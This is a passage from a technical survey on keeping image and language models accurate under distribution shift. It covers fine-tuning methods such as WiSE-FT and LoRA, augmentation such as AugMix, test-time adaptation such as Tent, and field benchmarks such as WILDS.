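| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on familiar data, against 82.9% for the linear probe. Under shift, the linear probe won on eight of the ten tests, though most of its lead came from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Consistent with the theory's conditions, full fine-tuning won on the two close remakes, where the new pictures hardly differ from the old, and on Living-17, by 71% to 66%, when the team used a network with weaker pre-trained features.

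Fitting a linear probe and then fine-tuning the whole network gave the best average accuracy, 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% under shift. The output layer is already good when the features start to change, so the errors are smaller and the features move less. In the invented example, the probe leaves no error, so fine-tuning would change nothing. On Living-17, the features moved less than a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, because the first stage adds little.

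Fine-tuning the whole network doesn't always reduce accuracy under shift. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer on one DomainNet image style at a time and tested it on the others. Across seven fine-tuning methods, accuracy on the new styles closely tracked ordinary accuracy, with no trade-off between the two. Their network was pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection rather than on web data, so it may have had less robustness to lose.

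### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP can start fine-tuning with a good output layer, because the text vectors of the class names already serve as one. It still loses robustness, so a random output layer can't be the only cause. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that they apply after training. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes the zero-shot model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned model's weights θ₁ and uses

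(1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that runs as fast as either original. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model, in per cent, with α = 0.5.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| New linear layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
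| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT on full fine-tuning | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was averaged from on every test. Wortsman and colleagues reported gains over prior work of 4 to 6 percentage points under distribution shift and 1.6 points on ImageNet. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, WiSE-FT improved on the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

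It is easiest to see why averaging the weights helps when only the last layer differs between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a kettle a score of 8 for "kettle" and 3 for "toaster", and the fine-tuned model gives 4 and 6. The averages are 6 and 4.5, so the averaged model answers "kettle", as the more confident zero-shot model did. In tests, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average usually matched the model that was better on each kind of picture.

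This explanation doesn't carry over directly to whole networks. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because one network was fine-tuned from the other and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, but why it stays high is still an open question.

A model soup extends the idea by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead limits the change during training. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, thin matrices of rank 8 contain 12,288 numbers in total, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. Training so few weights saves memory, but it can still change a network's answers a great deal.

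### ImageNet-RIB: fine-tuning on small, unusual datasets

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on over a million ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a shop is more likely to have a few thousand pictures in a particular style. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built from eight shifted versions of ImageNet: the five in the WiSE-FT table, ImageNet-C, and two sets of photographs that software has turned into cartoons or drawings.

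The team fine-tunes a model on one of the eight sets and tests it on the other seven, then repeats this for each set. If A₀(j) is the model's accuracy on set j before fine-tuning and A_i(j) is its accuracy after fine-tuning on set i, the score for set i is

RI(i) = (1/7) · Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A₀(j)]

Averaging this score over the eight sets gives the mean change in accuracy on data the model was not fine-tuned on. The table shows this mean, in percentage points, for vision transformers of the same design. These models had all already been fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the column headings give only the first stage of their training.

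| Method | ImageNet-1K | Full ImageNet | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probe | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| EWC (protects weights that mattered before) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT, equal weights | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
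| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

The LAION-2B model started with the best average accuracy on the eight sets, about 61%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to about 23%. The model trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes rose from about 43% to 44%, so it was the more accurate of the two after fine-tuning.

Fitting a linear probe before full fine-tuning hardly helped the LAION-2B model. These models already had a trained output layer for the right classes, so the mechanism Kumar and colleagues described can't explain much of the loss. The linear probe alone protected the model best, but it also learned less. On sketches, for example, it reached 79.3% accuracy on its training pictures, compared with 98.0% for full fine-tuning.

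### Why did the web-trained models lose so much?

Hwang and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including chance and unusual picture styles. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same losses. When the team fine-tuned on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, the LAION-2B model still lost 16.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 32.0 on sketches, while the ImageNet-1K model gained 0.4 and 1.5.

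CLIP's training method alone doesn't cause the collapse either. The team fine-tuned three smaller CLIP models, using class names as the output layer. The models had been pre-trained on data from LAION collections of different sizes. The one pre-trained on 100 million pictures lost 7.3 points, the one on 400 million lost 23.8, and the one on 2 billion lost 33.0.

The paper identifies the size of the fine-tuning set as a major cause. When the team fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet images per class, its accuracy collapsed on both ordinary and shifted images. The drop was smaller with more images per class.

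The learning rate probably matters too. The main experiments used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every method and model, which may suit an ImageNet model but be too high for CLIP. The team tried three smaller rates on the LAION-2B model, down to 0.00005. These reduced the loss of robustness, but it remained much larger than the 5.5 points lost by the model pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection at the original rate, so the learning rate explains only part of the difference.

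Two results still suggest that the training was unusually disruptive. The LAION-2B model got worse at ImageNetV2, even though the validation photographs were of the same kind as the million or so it had already trained on. And when the team used LoRA on a LAION-2B model with class names as the output layer, average accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 1%, which looks more like a failed training run than ordinary forgetting. By comparison, the large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet lost only 4.8 points under shift. The 38-point loss therefore illustrates the risk of small datasets and untuned settings rather than the normal effect of fine-tuning.

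Work on language models may explain why heavily pre-trained networks are more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on a reasoning test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 3% worse at following instructions, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning.

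To find the cause, the team trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pre-trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Longer pre-training improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights, and beyond some point the extra damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement.

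This could also explain the results for CLIP, but neither study tested this. Hwang and colleagues used ready-made models, so they couldn't vary the length of pre-training separately from the variety of the data. The effect didn't appear in language models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 or more for OLMo-1B, so these models may not have reached the point where the effect begins.

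### When fine-tuning improves robustness

Fine-tuning can make vision-language models that answer questions more robust. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google model, on about 444,000 questions about pictures. They tested it on nine other datasets, with changes such as reworded questions, edited pictures and poor-quality photographs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and all the methods in it used LoRA.

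| Method | Familiar questions | Average of nine shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe | 78.2 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat every other method in the table, and averaging with the old weights, as WiSE-FT does, made the model worse. WiSE-FT relies on the original model being good at something the fine-tuned one has lost. PaliGemma was weak on all these tests before fine-tuning, so averaging mostly weakened what it had learned. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning to give the short answers that the scoring requires. Several tests also reuse questions or pictures from the same source as the training data, but accuracy also rose on the three collections most different from that data, from 20.1% to 37.8%.

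Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did less harm here because PaliGemma kept its pre-training structure and objective, whereas image classifiers usually get a new output layer and objective. The evidence is mixed. In a small test in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), further training on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web slightly improved CLIP's accuracy on other tasks, while training on 100,000 labelled ImageNet pictures slightly reduced it. But the two runs differed in both pictures and objective. Hwang and colleagues changed only the objective. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model by matching pictures with text, it lost 36.6 points instead of 37.4. Keeping the pre-training objective therefore does little good if the fine-tuning data are too few or too narrow.

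### Language models that learn to reason

Developers often fine-tune language models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested models at many points during both stages. Performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems often peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while performance on familiar ones kept improving. Unlike the image networks that Andreassen and colleagues studied, these models became worse on unfamiliar problems in absolute terms.

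Reinforcement learning restored the lost ability but typically didn't raise it above the early peak, and it worked only if supervised fine-tuning had stopped within a certain range. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar recovery in models that answer questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Reinforcement learning improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar data, especially the latter, and most of the improvement came in the first few passes. These models started from the supervised version with the best validation score, so the gains don't show that reinforcement learning would beat a version from earlier in training.

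Supervised fine-tuning need not cause this loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that it generalises well if the training prompts are varied and the answers include the reasoning steps. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far a model's output probabilities can drift during training. This method matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on familiar tasks and did better on unfamiliar ones.

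### Choosing a method

For the large CLIP model, full fine-tuning scored 1.0 point higher than training only a new linear layer on ImageNet, but 4.0 points lower on the shifted tests. If a shop had a mixture of ImageNet-like and shifted pictures, full fine-tuning would make fewer mistakes than the linear layer only if less than 20% of the pictures were shifted. WiSE-FT scored higher than both methods on both kinds of test, so with it the shop wouldn't have to choose between accuracy on usual pictures and accuracy on unusual ones.

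Good fine-tuning settings are hard to find because a model can lose robustness with little change in its accuracy on ordinary test images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with two learning rates, one ten times the other. Accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift.

With WiSE-FT, the search takes less compute because trying another value of α requires no new training. But the usual choice of 0.5 can be far from the best. In ImageNet-RIB, giving the old weights 90% of the total instead of half cut the LAION-2B model's loss from 21.6 points to 2.4. However, Hwang and colleagues chose that ratio by looking at the test results, and a model so close to the original has also learned less from the new pictures.

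Newer methods add constraints during training. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) limits how each picture's vector moves so that the vectors keep their relative arrangement. Such methods can restrict learning too much. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, FTP, which limits how far each layer's weights can move, did best on the most unfamiliar questions but scored 81.8% on familiar ones, 4.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

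With only a few pictures per class, a linear probe is the safest start because it leaves CLIP's features unchanged and has few settings to get wrong. With more data, the shop can fine-tune the whole network and average it with the original. In either case, the shop should set aside some labelled pictures of the unusual kinds it expects, such as drawings or dim photographs, and use them to choose the learning rate and α.

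## Training with altered data and adapting at test time

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning mainly preserves robustness it gained in pre-training. If the model has always performed poorly on noisy photographs from a cheap camera, its developers need another remedy. They can train it on noisy photographs, remove the noise from each photograph before the model processes it, or adapt the model to the new photographs during use, without labels.

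### Training on noisy copies

Data augmentation means changing the training pictures while keeping their labels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10's training pictures, at a strength chosen at random for each batch. The table compares this network with three others: one with ordinary training, one trained with a filter that removes fine detail from every picture, and one trained with AutoAugment, a varied set of changes chosen by an automatic search. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five severities of each corruption.

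| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Detail filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Training on noise greatly improved accuracy under shot noise but made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, where high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next and low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture. Photographs are strongest in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it does most damage to the fine detail. A network trained on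 noise learns to rely on the low frequencies, which fog and low contrast alter.

To check this, the team added noise limited to the very lowest frequencies. The normally trained network then had less than half the error rate of the one trained on noise.

The team also tried to make a network more robust to fog by training it on noise with the same mix of frequencies, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but not the low frequencies, which contain most of the information in a photograph.

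Training on images altered in more varied ways avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them.

### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined varied changes with a penalty for inconsistent answers. For each training picture, the program

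1. makes three altered versions, each by applying one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels;
2. averages the three versions, using random weights that add up to 1;
3. blends this average with the original picture in a random proportion;
4. repeats the first three steps to get a second altered copy.

A long series of operations can distort a picture beyond recognition. Blending lets the program use many operations while keeping the object visible.

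The network then predicts class probabilities p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two copies. If y is the right label, the training loss is

L = −log p₀(y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions differ. With M as their average,

JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)], where KL(p, M) = Σ_c p(c) · log[p(c)/M(c)]

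The weight λ on the divergence is 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021). Suppose the only classes are "kettle" and "toaster", and a network gives the correct class, "kettle", a probability of 90% for the original image and the first altered copy but only 30% for the second. The divergence between the three predictions is 0.19, which adds 2.3 to the loss, while the ordinary term is 0.1. Training therefore changes the network a good deal, even though its answer for the original was right.

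On CIFAR-10's corrupted pictures, random operations alone lowered one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty as well lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean pictures fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The gain looks somewhat smaller compared with the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for another ResNet-50. Adding training pictures repainted in the style of artworks lowered the corruption error to 64.9% but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

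AugMix is still in use. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes it as one way to train medical image classifiers, and several methods for adapting CLIP use it to make altered copies of each new image. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that robustness to corruption doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data, so larger models haven't made such training redundant. But the networks in the original AugMix experiments started from random weights, so those results don't show how much the method would help when fine-tuning a web-trained model.

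### Does the protection carry over to other corruptions?

AugMix leaves out blur, noise and every other operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution isn't enough, because blending several shifted copies of a picture closely resembles motion blur. In their tests, networks trained on such geometric changes did much better on motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did no better than usual.

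To measure this resemblance, they described each change by its average effect f on a network's features. The distance between a set of augmentations and a corruption c is then the distance to the closest augmentation a in a large sample:

d = min over a of |f(a) − average f(c)|

Using the minimum distance makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples. When the training data mixed impulse noise with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the pictures contained it. Across 512 combinations of nine operations, error tended to be lower when the minimum distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

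The team then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, at strengths that were about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives percentage error rates for ResNet-50s. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of each picture, and DeepAugment redraws pictures using another network whose internal workings have been disturbed.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
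|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth. Five networks that didn't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions, so the new test wasn't simply harder.

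An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on all but one of 13 corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy under shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but the training data included speckle noise, which is very similar. Accuracy in fog rose by only 0.6 points, though there was also less room for improvement.

Broad augmentation gives some general protection against corrupted images, but less than ImageNet-C scores suggest. A team that trains on simulated noise should test the model on corruptions that look quite different from that noise, and preferably on photographs from its own camera.

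### Noisy text

Developers of a language model can add typing errors to the questions in its fine-tuning data and keep the correct answers, as long as the errors don't change any numbers. If the results for images carry over to text, training on mistyped letters will help the model handle that kind of error, but will help much less with autocorrect errors. Developers could include both kinds, and could also penalise the model for answering the clean and misspelt versions of a question differently, as AugMix does with images.

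This use of noise differs from that of Guo and colleagues, who put random tokens into pre-training text. Their model also had to predict the noise, and they aimed to limit the damage from it.

### Tent: adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation needs no advance knowledge of the disturbance. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used method, which works through a network's normalisation layers. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who wrote the survey.) For each channel, meaning one of the features that a layer computes, such a layer turns a value x into

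x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. Normally μ and σ come from the training data and never change afterwards.

Tent first recalculates each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ from every new batch of pictures. Suppose a channel had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a darker camera halves all its values. A kettle that used to give 7, one standard deviation above the mean, now gives 3.5. With the old statistics, this would be 0.75 standard deviations below the mean. The new batch has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so with the new statistics the kettle is again one standard deviation above the mean.

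The second step changes γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to reduce the entropy of the predictions. For class probabilities p(c), entropy is

H = −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

and it is lower when the network is more confident. Tent takes one gradient step per batch, after answering, so the change affects only the next batch.

Lowering entropy makes a network more confident, whether or not its answer is right. If a network gives "kettle" 60% and "toaster" 40%, the entropy is 0.673. Moving to 70% and 30% lowers it to 0.611, even if the picture shows a toaster. The method relies on the network's confident answers being right more often than not, so that what it learns from them also helps with the uncertain ones.

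On ImageNet-C, recalculating the statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and the full Tent method gave 44.0%, compared with 51.7% for AugMix. But Tent didn't help on ImageNetV2. It also raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%; most of the predictions that network was learning from were already wrong.

### When adaptation fails

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network on CIFAR-10's 15 corruptions at five severities, in batches of 200. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. The simpler first step alone, recalculating the statistics, raised it by 12.2 points, over 90% of Tent's gain. Under the strongest impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

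Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 cases, all of them mild changes on which the network was already about 90% accurate or better. The largest loss was 1.1 points, under the slightest change in brightness. A shop whose pictures are usually good would therefore lose a little accuracy on most days but gain a lot on days when the pictures are bad.

Uneven batches are more dangerous. Suppose a channel gives about 8 for kettles and 2 for toasters. In a balanced batch the mean is 5, so kettles are above it and toasters below. If the batch is all kettles, the mean becomes 8, and the layer subtracts the signal that identifies a kettle. Mixed corruptions cause a similar problem, because a single mean can't suit both dark and bright pictures. Very small batches also give poor estimates of μ and σ. In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, Tent did only 1.2 points worse with batches of 32 than with batches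 of 128, so this problem mainly affects much smaller batches.

*MixTTA* (2026) tests three conditions on ImageNet-C: single pictures, mixed corruptions and very uneven classes. With uneven classes, the best combination of methods averaged 43.6% accuracy. Newer methods can therefore work in this setting, but they still get more than half the pictures wrong.

Errors can also build up over a long run. A network that labels every picture "kettle" with complete confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so Tent's objective can lead to a useless model. *RDumb++* (2026) describes this collapse on long, changing streams. An earlier remedy, RDumb, restores the original weights at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. This may reset the model while the adaptation is still useful, or only after the model has collapsed. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*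 (2026) adapts the resets to the model's condition, and its accuracy rose from 35.1% to 41.3% over 20 changes of corruption.

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse, but their longest run was 256 batches, which may be too short.

A collapse is hard to notice without labels, since a batch that the model labels entirely as "kettle" might really contain only kettles. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) addresses this by keeping a bank with one representative of each class. A healthy model assigns one representative to each class, so with 1,000 classes, each receives 0.1% of the bank. If the share assigned to a single class rises, the model is collapsing, regardless of the order in which the real pictures arrive.

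### Adapting CLIP

Developers can adjust more things in CLIP, including the wording and vectors of the class names. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on a mid-sized CLIP model. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of some of these methods. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the specialised subjects include aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

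| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Specialised subjects | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using selected pictures | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |
| TPT | The text around the class names | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | The vectors of the class names | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
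| OnZeta | An estimate of how common each class is | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |

No method was best on all three kinds of test. Adjusting the normalisation layers worked best for corruptions, which disturb the low-level patterns that those layers rescale. On specialised subjects, the top five methods all left CLIP's weights unchanged and collected information from earlier pictures. A few hundred photographs of aircraft give much more information about how aircraft types differ than a single photograph does.

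Tent helped CLIP far less than it helped the older networks. One probable reason is that this CLIP model is a transformer, whose normalisation layers already calculate μ and σ separately for each input, so Tent's first step has nothing to update. Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLIPTTA* that Tent also helps less because lowering entropy fits badly with the way CLIP learned to match pictures with texts. They replace entropy with a loss closer to CLIP's original one.

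TPT makes many altered copies of a picture, keeps those with confident predictions, and tunes the prompt to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction. It normally resets the prompt for each picture. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy dropped below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended at around 3%. Streams with an uneven mix of classes did less harm, and most of the methods they tested stayed close to zero-shot accuracy. MOON, which was designed for such streams, reached 71.0% when the classes arrived one after another, because it makes use of the imbalance.

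Extra computation often gains little accuracy for the time it takes. Increasing TPT's tuning steps from one to twenty raised its accuracy on one test from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Making more altered copies of each input raised accuracy almost as much with a single step.

### Cleaning the input first

Cleaning the input avoids the need to change the model, but it may remove something the model needs. Yin and colleagues' detail-removing filter raised accuracy under glass blur by 31 points, but lowered it by 4 points on clean pictures and by 8 in fog. They trained the network with the filter in place. A filter in front of an unchanged network may do worse, because that network was trained on pictures that still had the detail.

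Spelling correction involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a corrector repairs 90% of misspelt words and wrongly changes 1% of correct ones, such as unusual names. In a 100-word text with ten errors, it leaves one error and adds about one, so the total falls to about two. In a text of the same length with one error, it usually repairs that error but adds about one elsewhere, so the total stays at about one. Product codes and surnames would be most at risk of wrong changes. A shop could reduce the harm by correcting only messages with many unknown words, or by giving the model both the original and the corrected text.

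### Adding noise inside the network

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise to a network's internal values instead of its training pictures. They passed clean and altered versions of each picture through a trained network and recorded how the values at one layer changed. They calculated a covariance matrix from these changes, then retrained the later layers on clean pictures while adding random noise with that covariance.

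The noise therefore varies most in the directions in which a change such as motion blur moves the values, and the later layers learn to ignore those directions. On a small network that recognises clothing, this raised accuracy under fairly strong motion blur from 30% to 64%, while noise of the same overall strength without that structure gave 29%. On rotated pictures, the structured noise raised accuracy from 28% to 63%.

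Protection against one disturbance rarely carried over to others. Internal noise shaped by blur did little to protect against rotation, although benefits did transfer between Gaussian and impulse noise, and between snow and brightness. Stronger internal noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. The method needs disturbed copies of the training pictures, so a developer could train on those copies directly instead. Preble and colleagues compared the method with direct training only for deliberate attacks, where direct training worked better.

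### What the methods cost

The table lists the gains and losses in percentage points of accuracy. The rows come from different networks and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Disturbances not used in training | Extra computing | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise (CIFAR-10) | −2.6 | +23.7 for glass blur, −18.0 for fog | Very little, during training | Needed |
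| AugMix (ImageNet) | +1.5 | +5.3 on ten dissimilar corruptions | Three versions of each picture, during training | Needed |
| Tent (older networks) | No loss on ImageNet | +13.3 on CIFAR-10's corruptions, none on ImageNetV2 | One gradient step per batch, in use | Needed |
| TPT (CLIP) | +2.1 | +2.7 on natural shifts, none on ImageNet-C | 0.35 seconds per picture, in use | Needed |
| OnZeta (CLIP) | +4.4 | +2.7 on natural shifts, +3.9 on ImageNet-C | Usually 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per picture for methods of this type | Only CLIP's output vectors |
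| Detail filter (CIFAR-10) | −3.9 | +5.7 on average, −8.1 for fog | Very little, in use | Needed to retrain behind the filter |
| Shaped internal noise | Lower with stronger noise | Little, except between similar disturbances | Retraining of the later layers | Needed |

Training is done once, but adapting at test time requires extra computation for every picture. DiffTPT, which generates its altered copies with a separate image model, takes 21 seconds per picture, or nearly 44 hours for all of ImageNet-A. Adaptation can also require more memory. Zero-shot CLIP used 0.75 GiB in these tests and TPT used 3.80 GiB, so TPT may need too much memory for a small device.

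A business that uses a closed model through an online service usually can't change the model's weights, so cleaning the input may be its only option from this table. A business that controls its own model can train it with broad augmentation first. It can add adaptation later if its images arrive in large, mixed batches and someone regularly checks a labelled sample for signs of collapse.

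## Evidence from hospitals, field cameras and other sites of use

A corruption test changes only one thing about a picture. When a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's images, the scanner, the patients and the labelers' habits may all differ. Labels are also scarce because only experts can provide them, and someone has to deal with each wrong answer. Field studies are therefore harder to interpret than laboratory tests, but they come closer to measuring the losses users face.

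### WILDS: real changes of place and time

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the place, time or people change between training and testing, as they do in practice. One has 455,954 small pieces of lymph node slides from five hospitals, and the model must find tumours at a hospital absent from its training data. Another has 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 fixed cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. The table gives results for standard networks of the time.

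| Task | What is new | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in photographs | Camera location | Macro F1 (%) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Heads of wheat in fields | Country | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |

F1 combines precision P, the share of a model's "leopard" labels that are right, with recall R, the share of leopards it finds:

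F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 averages this over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

A lower score at a new site doesn't prove that the shift caused the loss, because the new pictures may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded heads are difficult to tell apart for any model. Let A(S, T) be the accuracy of a model trained at site S and tested at site T. The observed drop then has two parts:

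A(S, S) − A(S, T) = [A(S, S) − A(T, T)] + [A(T, T) − A(S, T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the loss from having trained in the wrong place. Koh and colleagues estimated this loss for wheat and satellite images by adding some images from the new places or years to the training data and testing on the same kind of images as before. The losses of 13.7 and 16.3 points therefore reflect the shift itself. The tumour figures compare different hospitals, so some of that 22.9-point loss could come from harder slides.

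Average accuracy on the satellite images can also hide poor performance in a particular region. In one example, accuracy was about 55% in the Americas and 33% in Africa, which had far fewer training images.

WILDS includes only shifts that caused large drops in performance, so it doesn't measure the typical drop when a model is used at a new site. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that didn't cause large drops, including a test of recognising objects in images taken from cars in new locations.

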